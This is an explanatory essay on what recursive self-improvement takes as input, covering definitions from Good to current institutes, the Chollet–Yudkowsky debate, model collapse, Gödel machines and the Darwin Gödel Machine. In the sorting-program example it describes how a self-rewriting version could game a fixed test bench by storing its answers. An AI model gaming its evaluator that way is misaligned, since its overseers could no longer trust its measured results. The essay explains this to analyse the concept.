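# What recursive self-improvement takes as input: the environment and a self-representation, or only the system's own outputs

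## Recursive self-improvement and the three things a loop can take in

Recursive self-improvement is the idea that an artificial intelligence (AI) system could improve its own ability to make improvements, so that each round makes the next more effective. The idea dates from the 1960s, when the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a capable enough machine would do it better than its designers. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, in which machines design ever better machines and far surpass human intelligence. One objection is that a system that learns from itself must get worse, since language models trained on the text of earlier language models can lose accuracy and variety, an effect called model collapse. Whether this objection applies to recursive self-improvement depends on what the system takes in at each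 round.

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which something proposes a change to the system, something may check whether the change is good, and the changed system, its successor, then repeats the steps. The successor can be an edited copy of the same program or a new model built from scratch. The "self" does not have to be a single program editing its own code. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the word in a purely structural sense, for a process that feeds back into itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) allows for a loop that includes human researchers, AI agents, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure, as long as each cycle's gains add to the capacity for further gains.

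### Repeated and recursive improvement

Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, distinguishes three levels at which software can change itself. At the lowest, modification, a program rewrites its own code without getting better, as some computer viruses do to escape detection. At the next, improvement, the program gets better but the method of search stays the same. A genetic algorithm, for instance, tries many settings of a program's parameters, scores each against a fixed measure and keeps the best. The gains shrink once the easy ones are gone. At the highest level, recursive improvement, the system "gets better at getting better". Each version is better than the last at producing its successor, and entirely different algorithms may replace the original several times over. In 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working example of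 recursive improvement.

A program can improve itself without reaching the top level, recursive improvement. Yampolskiy's example, which he credits to Francis Heylighen, is a compiler that optimises code for speed and is run on its own source code. In his illustrative figures, the first pass makes the compiler 20% more efficient, the second 3%, and after a few more passes the gain is zero. The faster compiler still applies the same optimisations, so it has nothing new to try on code it has already optimised. Yampolskiy therefore classes this as ordinary improvement. Adding memory does not count as recursive improvement either, because it does not make a system better at improving itself, but a system that engineered a faster type of memory would qualify.

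*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) turns the distinction into a test. The test measures the work a system needs to improve itself by a given amount, with a fixed evaluator deciding how large each improvement is. A round shows recursive gain if the system helped to produce its successor, and the successor then needs less work for a comparable further improvement or achieves a larger one with the same resources. Suppose a system spends 100 hours of computing on a successor that is 5% better. The round shows recursive gain if the successor needs only 80 hours for the next 5%, but if it also needs 100, the process is only repeating itself. Sunehag uses the term recursive self-improvement only when such gains occur along a whole chain of successors.

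This test does not imply an explosion. If the first improvement takes w steps of work, then the work needed for improvements of the same size, with the same information supplied, can fall at most w − 1 times in a row, because each reduction saves at least one step. One of Sunehag's examples is a modest search program that divides a catalogue into groups as it searches, so that later searches can start from those groups. The test also distinguishes recursion from speed, since progress can accelerate because more people and machines join in, even while each comparable improvement takes more work than the one before.

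The entry on recursive self-improvement at LessWrong, a discussion site, gives human history as an example of self-improvement without recursion. People hand down knowledge and infrastructure, but they make discoveries with the same brain people had fifty thousand years ago. Whether this is recursive depends on what counts as part of the improver. If the improver includes notation, instruments and libraries, it has changed a great deal.

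In software, researchers can directly compare runs in which the improver is fixed with runs in which it can change. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, built agents whose "meta agent", the part that rewrites the program, can also rewrite itself. An earlier system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, used a handwritten step to decide what to change next. For the task of designing rewards for a four-legged robot, *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) reports a score of 0.213 with a fixed meta agent and 0.372 with one that improves itself, over five runs each. This is evidence that a better improver helps. It does not demonstrate a self-accelerating process, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, because the underlying language model, the tasks and the evaluation method were all fixed.

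### Self-representation, environment and own outputs

A loop can take in three kinds of input. A *self-representation* is a description of the system that the system can read and act on, such as its source code, its training recipe or a record of its failures. The *environment* is everything outside the system's current state that can give it feedback, including data, rules, tests, measurements, users and experiments. The system's *own outputs* are the text, images or other samples it has produced, when they are used to train it.

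Real loops combine these inputs. In *Hyperagents*, the meta agent receives the location of its own code and the results of earlier evaluations. Both the code and the record of results are self-representations, but the results come from tests in the environment.

The term "own outputs" here covers only outputs that return as training material for a successor. Without this condition, it would cover almost every self-improving system, since almost all of them generate their own candidates, and a proposed change to a program is an output in the everyday sense. Outputs are also not a substitute for a self-representation. Someone who reads the source code of a sorting program can see how it sorts and find the slow step. Ten thousand lists sorted by the program would not reveal its method, because two programs with entirely different methods can produce identical lists.

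What counts as outside input depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. Developers often run a language model inside a controller, a program that writes prompts for the model and checks its answers. Sunehag observes that a prompt from the controller is an input if the system is the model alone, but an internal product if the system is the whole workflow. A claim that a loop is "closed" therefore means little unless its author says what the system includes. Yampolskiy left open whether recursive self-improvement could run in an isolated system or would need contact with the internet, people or other agents. He held that redesigned code needs testing, but tests can be run inside or outside the system.

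### Proposing a change and judging it

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) formalizes self-improvement as a decision about whether to replace a current agent p with a proposed agent q. A gate V must return 1 to accept q or 0 to reject it, and q replaces p only if V(p, q) = 1. The gate may be a test suite, an automated reviewer or a reward model, which is a model that scores outputs. Actual quality is a separate quantity, J, and q is a real improvement only if J(q) > J(p). The gate can therefore accept a change that lowers J or reject one that raises it.

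A system can write every candidate modification without controlling how candidates are selected. In *Hyperagents*, the agents write all the modifications, and a separate phase then scores each modified agent on the tasks. High scorers are more likely to become parents of the next generation, and in the main experiments the agents could not edit this selection rule. A loop can also have no selection step, so each new version replaces the last simply because it is newer.

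### Training by imitation and training by reward

With language models, the two steps overlap because one training run both produces the successor and shapes its behavior. Developers train these models in two main ways.

In imitation, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in existing text. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) gives the example that training should raise the probability of "jumps" after "The quick brown fox". Over a whole text, training aims to maximise the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to each token that actually came next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the first stage, called pre-training, exposes a model to billions or trillions of examples. Developers may later apply the same objective to a smaller, chosen set of examples,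 or to the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, a technique called distillation. The objective does not measure truth or quality, so where the examples contain a mistake, a model that reproduces it scores better than one that corrects it.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The scores may reflect human preferences or come from a verifier, a fixed procedure that checks correctness. With a verifier, the goal is to maximise the average reward of the model's own answers, as defined in *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025). Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, describe the method as guess-and-check, in which the model trains on its own guesses with the usual next-token objective, but each guess is weighted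 in proportion to its reward.

Their main experiment shows how much the check contributes. The task, parity, was to decide whether a list of 50 bits contains an odd or an even number of ones. A quarter of the training examples included the intermediate steps, and the rest gave only the answer. Models trained only by imitation stayed at chance when they always chose the most likely continuation, even after about ten million examples. When the researchers then rewarded correct answers, accuracy rose rapidly with only a tiny fraction as many further examples.

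Simple arithmetic accounts for the jump. After imitation, the model writes out the steps a quarter of the time and gets those answers right. Otherwise it guesses, and is right half the time. The ratio of worked answers to guesses is therefore 1:3. If the model retrains on only its correct answers, the ratio becomes 2:3 after one round, 4:3 after two and 8:3 after three. If it retrains on all its answers without checking them, the ratio stays at 1:3, apart from chance drift. In both cases the model generates every training sample itself. But Tsilivis and colleagues assumed that the original data already contained good worked examples, so the reward amplified a skill the model already had.

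### Two loops worked through

Suppose a program can rewrite its own sorting routine, which starts as a selection sort. This scans the list for the smallest item, puts it first, and repeats with what is left, taking about 50 million comparisons for 10,000 items. In each round, the program reads the routine's source code, writes an altered version and passes it to a separate test bench. The bench runs the old and new versions on the same lists, checks that the lists come out in order, and times both. If the new version is a merge sort, which sorts the two halves of the list separately and then combines them, it needs fewer than 130,000 comparisons. The bench records a shorter time, and the new version replaces the old.

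This loop takes in a self-representation, which is the source code, and the environment, which consists of the lists, the correctness check and the clock. The bench checks the sorted lists, but no later version is trained to imitate them. Among the versions that sort correctly, the one measured as fastest survives, so this is an outside-judged loop. The bench is fallible, because unless someone kept supplying new lists, a version that merely stored the answers to the bench's own lists would always measure fastest, though it would be useless on any others. As described, the loop is also only repeated improvement, because the part that writes new versions never changes. It would become recursive if the program could rewrite that part too, and later improvements then took less work to find.

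A text generator trained repeatedly on its own writing is an example of an output-only loop. Developers train a first model to imitate text written by people. The model generates a million passages, and the developers train a new model from scratch to imitate them. The new model then replaces the old one, without any comparison between the two, and generates the next million. After the start, the only new material that enters the loop is the system's own outputs. Neither the model nor the developers revise the training recipe, and nobody checks the passages against anything. Training does compute a score, but it measures only how closely the new model matches its predecessor's text. If the predecessor puts Canberra in New Zealand in one out of twenty passages on the subject, the best-scoring successor will do so at the same rate.

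A small change can turn a loop that takes in only its own outputs into one that also takes in something from outside, or the reverse. If an editor removes the false passages before each round of training, the generator still writes every word, but what its successor learns now depends on an outside judgement. If the sorting program accepts any version that it predicts will be faster, without running it, the loop no longer uses the clock or the test lists. Outside input does not require human labour. The test bench can run unattended all night, and its measurements still come from outside the program.

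The results on model collapse count directly against recursive self-improvement if both involve the output-only loop. But if people usually use the term "recursive self-improvement" for a loop with an outside judge, a proof about the text generator doesn't show what the sorting program can do.

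## What the main definitions say goes into the loop

Researchers and philosophers have defined recursive self-improvement, under various names, since the early 1960s. Most were more interested in the loop's results than in its inputs, so few list the inputs. Those who list them include a description of the machine's own design and some form of outside teaching or testing. None of the definitions below describes a system that retrains on its own text.

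### Good and Minsky in the 1960s

I. J. Good gave two accounts of machines that design better machines, and the earlier one is more explicit about inputs. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) suggested that engineers first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard and then, at much greater expense, one with that of a baby. People would train the second machine as they train a baby, by demonstration, by positive and negative reinforcement (roughly, reward and punishment) and later by talking to it. Good then proposed, in a single sentence, that they educate it, "teach it its own construction" and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. The education comes from the environment, and the knowledge of its construction is a self-representation.

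In an endnote to the same essay, Good asked when a machine should reinforce itself if no teacher rewards it. He suggested that a machine that sorts objects into classes check whether the members of each class also resemble one another in properties it had not used for sorting. For example, if it groups animals by the shape of their teeth and the animals in each group also share a diet, the grouping probably reflects a real difference, and the machine should strengthen the process that produced it. The machine evaluates its own work, but unlike a text generator that imitates its own passages, it checks that work against facts that its earlier decisions did not determine.

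Later authors usually quote the second account. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man", and his argument for an intelligence explosion starts from this definition. The definition compares the machine's intellectual performance with that of humans and includes nothing about what the machine knows of its own design. The argument does not strictly need the machine to have that knowledge, since an engineer can design a good machine without a blueprint of the engineer. However, Good thought that people would have to understand more about the human brain or human thought before they could design the first ultraintelligent machine.

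Good describes the outside inputs in the text around his definition. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a large artificial neural network, connected to organs of input and output, that would learn from experience through reinforcement. An instructor would teach it in ordinary language, and later it would teach the instructor. Good also wanted tests that the machine could not pass by memory alone. For example, he proposed shuffling the starting positions of chess pieces, because a program could otherwise beat a grandmaster with a stored opening trap, which he called a hollow victory. These proposals all concern the first machine. He did not predict the designs of its successors, writing only, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

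Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI research, wrote in September 1966 that to improve itself, a program would need to know roughly how it solves problems and have "some ability to recognize an improvement when it found one". With a model of its own workings, it could treat self-improvement as one more problem to solve. He thought the programs of his day were not quite smart enough to do this, because they could improve only programs much simpler than themselves. Scientific American reprinted the passage in *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*.

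Yampolskiy also quotes Minsky on what happens as the machine improves "both itself and its model of itself". The model has to change along with the machine. If a program replaces its selection sort with a merge sort but keeps the old description of itself, in the next round it will look for the slow step in code that no longer runs. Minsky is less clear about the environment. He required the program to recognise improvements, but he named no data, tests or measurements it could use. A chess program, for example, would get an outside signal from a match against its previous version, but not from its own prediction that it had improved.

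The mathematician John von Neumann, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, considered automata that build other automata. He held that this process is "degenerative" below a critical size and can become explosive above it, with each automaton producing others more complex than itself. So the early literature already allowed for a chain of machines that gets worse. For von Neumann, the outcome depended on the complexity of the builder and how the process was arranged. His automata construct their successors, and he doesn't mention imitating samples of a predecessor's output in this passage.

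### Yudkowsky's seed AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, coined the term "seed AI" in 1998 for a first system from which improvement could start. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2007) defines it as an AI designed for "self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". This definition includes a self-representation, and Yudkowsky describes how it could deepen. At the lowest stage, the AI can rewrite code without changing the algorithm, as an optimising compiler does. Next, it can recognise that two different pieces of code serve the same purpose. Later, it can connect a simple measure of its own thinking, such as how quickly it retrieves a concept, to the algorithm responsible, which lets it invent and test alternatives. At the highest stage, it can trace a general idea of intelligence through its own thinking down to its source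 code and stored data, though what it invents may still not be an improvement.

The text also includes an outside evaluator. A young seed AI would have to start by improving small parts of itself, using simple, clear-cut performance measures supplied by its programmers, who would still do most of the improving at that point. Yudkowsky rejected the idea that a system could bootstrap itself from an unintelligent core, and treated recursive self-improvement as something a capable AI might do rather than an easy way to create one. In a mailing-list reply, *Re: strong and weakly self improving processes*, Yudkowsky (2006) said that many of his opinions had changed since he wrote the text in 2002.

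His December 2008 blog post "Recursive Self-Improvement" argues, according to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, that a process good at developing other processes should either flatline or take off explosively once it is turned on itself. Steady progress at a human pace would be very unlikely, because a slow takeoff would need "exactly the right law of diminishing returns", as LessWrong quotes him. Turning a process on itself requires access to that process, so the argument implies a self-representation. It does not establish whether the process also needs new data or tests.

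In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky widened the subject, saying he would now talk about "capability gain", meaning how the power of a cognitive system grows with more resources and further optimisation. Recursive self-improvement was only one factor in that question. As evidence he cited his earlier analysis of returns on cognitive investment, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), where he argued from the growth of hominid brains over the last few million years that each addition to brain size had brought increasing returns. This argument is about the benefits of extra cognitive capacity and doesn't change the list of what recursive self-improvement takes as input.

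### Omohundro, Chalmers and Bostrom

Yampolskiy reports that one tendency the computer scientist Steve Omohundro expected in self-improving systems is a "balance drive". The system moves resources from parts of itself where a little more would help less to parts where it would help more. If an extra gigabyte of memory would make its planning 3% better but its vision only 1% better, and both matter equally, it should give the gigabyte to planning. To work this out, the system has to know which parts it has and what each contributes, so Omohundro's argument requires a self-representation. The system also needs estimates of the gains, which could come from trials or from its own predictions.

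In Yampolskiy's summary, the philosopher David Chalmers argued by mathematical induction that if a system AI₀ can produce a slightly more capable AI₁, and each later system can do the same, then AIₙ is superintelligent after enough generations. The argument assumes a "proportionality thesis", that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design further AIs.

How much capability the chain gains depends heavily on this thesis. If every generation is 10% more capable than the last, the fiftieth successor is about 117 times as capable as the first system. If the gain starts at 10% but halves with each generation, capability levels off about 21% above the first system's. The induction treats the capacity to design as a single quantity, with no separate terms for data, experiments or knowledge of one's own design, although any of these could decide whether the thesis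 is true. If each generation needed more expensive experiments than the last, for example, the gains might shrink even though every system was cleverer than its designer.

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, breaks the hypothesis into three claims: some quantity grows (here, the general intelligence of self-improving machines), the growth accelerates, and it continues until there is a radical break in human history. None of these claims concerns what the machines learn from. Thorstad also describes a growth model from Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. This growth is hyperbolic, which is faster than exponential.

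The input in Thorstad's criticism is research effort rather than data. He argues that good ideas become harder to find. In the United States, the number of drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, engineers doubled the capacity of computer chips about every two years, but the productivity of the research behind it fell eighteenfold. This objection differs from the one based on model collapse because it applies even to a system with perfect knowledge of its own code and unlimited access to outside tests.

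### Yampolskiy and the definitions now in use

The phrase "better at getting better" does not specify what the system works with, but Yampolskiy fills in some of this elsewhere in the paper. Successive versions may have almost no code in common, so he asks what the "self" refers to, and suggests avoiding the question by reading RSI as "Recursive Source-code Improvement". On this reading, the system builds a different system that is better at achieving the same goals. A system that improves source code presumably has to be able to read it, which implies a self-representation.

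Yampolskiy is more direct about testing. One route to improvement is to search all programs up to a certain length for one that is provably better. The Gödel machine is a variant of this approach. The search would find a better program if there were one, but it takes far too much computing to be practical. On the other route, the system uses some scientific competence "to engineer and test its own replacement". Yampolskiy adds that Nivel and Thórisson, who tried to make the idea of self-programming precise, also insisted on experiment because proofs of correctness were not tractable.

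Yampolskiy also explains why "better" is hard to define for a general system. One can compare single-purpose algorithms by speed or error rate, but a general system may improve in one area and decline in another. He therefore suggests approximating its intelligence with IQ tests adapted for machines. This is an external measure, although he does not describe who would run the tests. He also allows for people in the loop, and uses the term "indirect recursive improvement" for cases where a human scientist and an AI program do the work together.

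The LessWrong entry defines recursive self-improvement as making improvements "on one's own ability of making self-improvements". The system adjusts its own functionality to improve its performance. The entry does not mention data or tests. It implies a self-representation by claiming that neural networks, and large hand-coded projects such as the knowledge base Cyc, would have a harder time improving themselves than a system designed for the purpose. That would make sense if a system has to work on its own internals, which are hard to interpret in a neural network. But a neural network could also improve its training program, which is ordinary readable code.

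The *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* from the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit that works on security policy, describes a system that becomes capable of improving "its own architecture, training process, or underlying code". The changes must make the system meaningfully more capable, and the improved version must then make further improvements. The institute thinks this is already emerging at AI companies whose systems automate parts of their own development. Its description mentions no outside inputs. A training process needs data, but the data could be human text, experimental results or the system's own outputs.

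Current definitions are also vague about where ordinary development ends and recursive self-improvement begins. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the same institute, discusses how to distinguish the two. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, wrote in 2026 that recursively self-improving systems did not yet exist but "could arrive before most institutions are prepared" (quoted in Der Spiegel, 2026). Readers can understand this forecast only if they already have a definition in mind.

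### The definitions side by side

In the table, "stated" means the author makes the point explicitly, "implied" means the argument needs it, and "left out" means neither is true. The rows for Omohundro, Chalmers and Bostrom follow Yampolskiy's and Thorstad's accounts.

| Definition | What is improved | What the system knows about itself | What comes from outside | What counts as better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
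| Good, 1962 | Stated: the design of the next machine | Stated: its own construction | Stated: education, demonstration, reinforcement | Stated: larger and more economical |
| Good, 1965 | Stated: the design of machines | Left out of the definition | Stated for the first machine: instruction and experience; left out for its successors | Stated: surpassing human intellectual work |
| Minsky, 1966, in Scientific American | Stated: the program and its model of itself | Stated: a model of its own workings | Left out | Stated that the program must recognise an improvement; the measure left out |
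| Yudkowsky, 2007 | Stated: the AI's own code and algorithms | Stated: self-understanding, in stages | Stated for the early stages: work and performance measures from programmers | Stated: the programmers' measures at first, intelligence later |
| Yudkowsky's 2008 post | Stated: a process that develops other processes | Implied | Left out | Implied: more progress in developing processes |
| Omohundro | Stated: how the system divides its resources | Implied: its parts and what each contributes | Left out | Stated: higher overall performance |
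| Chalmers, 2010 | Stated: the capability of the next AI | Left out | Left out | Stated: greater intelligence |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Stated: the intelligence of artificial agents | Left out | Left out | Stated: greater intelligence |
| Yampolskiy | Stated: source code and the ability to improve it | Implied: its source code | Stated: tests, though they may run inside the system | Stated: speed, accuracy, machine IQ tests |
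| LessWrong | Stated: the ability to make self-improvements | Implied: an architecture it can work on | Left out | Stated: improved performance |
| Institute for Security and Technology | Stated: architecture, training process or code | Implied | Left out | Stated: meaningfully greater capability |

Only Good in 1962 and Yudkowsky in 2007 explicitly include both the environment and a self-representation in recursive self-improvement. Answering the argument from model collapse by saying that the usual definition already includes both therefore overstates what people have written. Minsky mentions the self-representation, and his program also needs some way to tell whether a change has helped. Yampolskiy mentions testing, and his system needs access to its own code. The accounts from Omohundro, LessWrong and the Institute for Security and Technology work only if the system has a self-representation,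 but they don't mention the environment. Chalmers and Bostrom mention neither in their arguments, in the form given here.

The claim is more accurate as a description of what the arguments require. Every definition requires the successor to be better than its predecessor, so there must be some reason for the improvement. A system might prove from its own source code that a change will help. Otherwise it has to test the change. A loop with neither a proof nor a test could still improve by luck, but nobody in the table bases a prediction of an intelligence explosion on luck.

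None of these authors defines the process as retraining on one's own text. The institute's definition comes closest because it includes the training process, but improving that process could also mean finding a faster algorithm or a better filter for human data. If a company trained each model on unfiltered text from the last, the result would meet this definition only if each model were meaningfully more capable than the one before. To show that recursive self-improvement is impossible, a critic would have to show that no combination of inputs produces the required gains, and using only the system's own outputs is just one of many combinations.

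Critics fairly object to definitions that leave out the inputs. Someone who argues that each generation will design a better one without mentioning where the necessary information comes from has skipped a step that could fail. François Chollet made a similar objection in 2017, before anyone had applied model collapse to the question.

### Chollet and Yudkowsky on the environment

Chollet, who created the widely used deep learning library Keras, wrote an essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", which Yudkowsky answered passage by passage in the reply published by MIRI. Chollet first objected that the theory treats intelligence as a "brain in jar" that can become arbitrarily intelligent whatever its situation. He argued that minds depend on their surroundings. Children who grow up without human culture do not develop human intelligence, he said, and a human brain in an octopus's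 body might not survive more than a few days. He compared tuning the brain alone to speeding up the conveyor belt in a factory and expecting the whole line to produce more. In his view, greater intelligence could come only from a "co-evolution of the mind, its sensorimotor modalities, and its environment".

Yudkowsky replied to Chollet that he knew of no major technical voice in the field, himself and Bostrom included, who claimed that problem-solving can go on independently of the environment. He also accepted as a mathematical truth that a system needs some experience to get from general assumptions to a specific problem. But he argued that Chollet had shown, at most, that some experience is necessary, not that the amount is large or that collecting it takes decades.

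His illustration was a rule for predicting a coin that may be biased, known as Laplace's rule of succession. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives the probability of heads on the next toss as

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

Before any tosses, the rule gives 1/2. Suppose the coin lands heads 73% of the time. After 9 heads in 12 tosses, the rule gives 10/14, or about 71%, and after 146 heads in 200, it gives 147/202, or about 73%. The rule starts with no information about this coin, but a dozen tosses bring its estimate close to the true rate. Without any observations, the estimate would stay at 50%.

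The coin example also answers Chollet's appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. That average includes worlds without any pattern, where a thousand heads in a row would be no evidence about the next toss. Yudkowsky replied that the real world has regularities, and that some methods can exploit many more of them than others. His position therefore requires an environment that supplies observations and is orderly enough for them to be informative.

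Yudkowsky argued that evolution had no reason to make human brains work without human company, because children nearly always had it. The failure of children to develop alone therefore does not show how much information their surroundings supply, or that an engineer could not build that information in. His main example of a system that needed very little outside information was AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go in three days by playing against itself, without any human games, and became far better than human players. He saw no sharp line between this and an AI that taught itself to reason or do science in a similar way.

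The example supports Yudkowsky on human data, since the program used none. It is weaker evidence about the environment in general, because the rules of Go determined the winner of every game instantly and without error, however many games the program played. Answers to scientific questions can seldom be checked this way, and in biology a single answer can take months of laboratory work. Yudkowsky said that his argument could perhaps be countered, but that he knew of no one who had yet done so.

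In another part of MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky roughly estimated how much the environment could slow AI progress. Chollet had written that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster in a virtual world, with computers but no new experiments in physics or biology. He guessed that progress might then be only 50 times as fast, because many of their experiments would still have to wait for the computers. If so, limits outside the researchers' brains would cancel 95% of the effect of their faster thinking.

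The two also disagreed about the word "recursive". Chollet wrote that most systems already improve themselves recursively: better manufacturing robots build better manufacturing robots, and wealthy investors make more money to invest. He thought that bottlenecks elsewhere keep such loops from growing exponentially. Yudkowsky answered that counting every positive feedback loop would include the chain reaction in a nuclear weapon, and that only loops much faster than the rest are worth singling out. Part of this dispute is about what belongs to the system. Chollet treated civilisation as the thing that improves itself, so he counted books, computers and the internet as parts of the improver, while Yudkowsky had in mind a single machine that could read the internet.

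## Self-representation: reading and changing one's own design

Most definitions of recursive self-improvement do not specify how a machine would use a description of itself. Schmidhuber (2003) gave a complete mathematical answer in *Gödel Machines*. A Gödel machine is a theoretical computer that can rewrite any part of its own software, but only after proving that the rewrite will help. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves. The machine starts with a formal description of its own hardware and software and of what its designers know about the environment, so the definition includes both a self-representation and the environment as inputs.

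### The Gödel machine

The machine runs in discrete steps, from t = 1 to the end of its lifetime at T. Its state s is a string of bits that includes the program p. Inputs from the environment arrive in one part of the state, and the machine writes its outputs, such as control signals for a robot, to another. Two parts of the program run side by side. One interacts with the environment and can use any ordinary learning method, while the other searches for proofs.

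The designers also supply a utility function, which defines success. In Schmidhuber's main example, this is the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

u(s, Env) = E_μ [ r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Env is the state of the environment, r(t) is the reward at step t, and E_μ is an average over the ways the environment might behave, weighted by their probabilities. The machine may not know these probabilities exactly.

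To prove anything about u, the machine needs axioms, which are statements it accepts without proof. Besides ordinary mathematics and probability theory, it has axioms about four things:

- the hardware: how each instruction changes the state from one step to the next;
- the initial software: the exact bits of the program at step 1, including the proof searcher;
- the environment: how inputs may depend on earlier outputs, which can range from "some computable probability distribution" to a completely predictable world;
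- rewards and utility: what each action costs, which inputs count as reward or punishment, and how these add up to the overall goal.

It may seem impossible for a program to contain a complete description of itself, because the description would have to contain another copy, and so on forever. Schmidhuber's reply is that a program can include a routine that prints the whole program. Programmers call a program that prints its own text a quine. This is one in Python:

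`c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)`

The text in quotation marks is a template for the whole line. The last instruction inserts a copy of the template into the template's own gap and prints the result, which is the original line. The program uses the same text as both the pattern and the data, so it needs only one stored copy.

The proof searcher tries short programs, called proof techniques, that write proofs. A technique can read any part of the machine's state, including the searcher's own code, but it can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, a valid inference or an observed fact. The searcher works in phases and gives shorter programs more time. If there are 10 possible instructions, a technique of length l has weight P = 1/10^l, and in phase i it runs for up to 2^i × P steps. In phase 20, a technique with two instructions gets about 10,000 steps and one with four gets about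 100.

The search ends when the machine proves a "target theorem" about a candidate rewrite, which Schmidhuber calls *switchprog*. A single bit, *switchbit*, determines whether the rewrite runs. In simplified notation, the theorem says that at some time t₁ in the near future

u(state with switchbit = 1) > u(state with switchbit = 0).

If there is still time before t₁, the machine sets the bit to 1 and transfers control to the new program. The new program can replace everything in the old program, including the proof searcher. It can also replace the utility function, but only if the machine has proved that the change is better according to the old utility function.

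Schmidhuber proves that any such rewrite is globally optimal in the sense that making it has a higher expected value than continuing to search. The right-hand side, where the bit stays at 0 and the search continues, already includes the value of every better rewrite the machine might find later. Suppose the machine would earn 100 if it never changed, 110 with a candidate rewrite, and 130 on average if it continued searching. The theorem is then false for this candidate, and a machine with consistent axioms cannot prove it. The same comparison covers a rewrite's effect on all later rewrites, so the machine needs no separate level of software to improve its improver.

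The machine can also learn after it starts. One instruction reads part of the current state and records it as a time-stamped theorem. If an input shows at step 5,000 that a door is locked, later proofs can use that fact. The machine might also prove that it should run experiments to learn more about its environment. However, it can't always read its own state directly. For example, the pointer that marks the current instruction changes while the machine is reading it, so the machine sometimes has to deduce the pointer's value from the code.

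### Why proof has been impractical

The theorem guarantees the quality of any rewrite the machine makes, but not that it will ever make one. As Gödel showed, any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove, so the machine has to ignore some real improvements. Schmidhuber answers that people cannot prove these improvements either, but people often adopt a change without proof because it worked in a trial. The guarantee also depends on the axioms. If they describe the environment wrongly, the machine can make a harmful rewrite based on a valid proof.

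The search is also very slow. Finding a proof technique takes roughly the technique's running time divided by its weight P. Schmidhuber treats 1/P as a constant because it does not grow with the difficulty of the problem, but it can be enormous. With 10 possible instructions, a 20-instruction technique that runs for 1,000 steps would take about 10²³ steps to find, or about three million years at a billion steps per second. The machine could later rewrite its searcher to be faster, but it has to find the first rewrite with the original searcher. Schmidhuber ends the paper by asking which useful theorems designers should add as axioms so that the machine does not have to start from nothing.

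Some improvements are easy to prove. Schmidhuber's example is doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher, which is plainly worth the moment it takes to make the change. The benefit of changing a modern AI system is seldom so easy to prove. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of giving a coding agent a tool that runs tests. The tool may help, or it may confuse an agent whose underlying model has learned to work with other tools. An experiment can show whether the tool helps, but no known set of axioms would settle the question.

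### From proof to trial

Researchers had used trials to test self-modifications before the Gödel machine. In the 1990s, Schmidhuber and colleagues built learning programs that could change how they changed themselves. Their "success-story algorithm" periodically checked whether the program had earned reward faster since each surviving change than before it, and undid the changes that failed this check. The program needed a record of its changes and rewards, but no axioms about why a change should work.

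The Self-Taught Optimizer, by Eric Zelikman and colleagues, tests code written by language models. Zhang, Hu and colleagues describe it as a system in which a "meta-agent" generates agents that solve tasks, and the system updates the meta-agent according to how good their solutions are. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, class the optimizer with systems that can rewrite the code around a language model, and note that it judges changes only by performance on outside benchmarks. One weakness is that skill at the tasks may differ from skill at self-improvement. For instance, a program that gets better at planning delivery routes does not necessarily get better at rewriting programs.

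The Darwin Gödel Machine avoids this mismatch by using programming as the task. It starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a small Python program that gives the model tools to run commands and edit files. Modifying this program is a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding should also get better at modifying itself.

In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the logs of the parent's test runs and proposes an improvement. The parent then edits a copy of its own code to make that improvement. The new agent attempts 10 benchmark tasks, and if it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. Every agent that can still edit code stays in the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

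The probability of choosing an agent as a parent is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of working children it already has. An agent that solves half the tasks and has nine working children gets a weight of 0.050. One that solves a fifth of them and has no children gets 0.047, so the two have almost the same chance. This keeps the search from concentrating on the current leader. The best agent from one run had ancestors that scored worse than their own parents at two points, and a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

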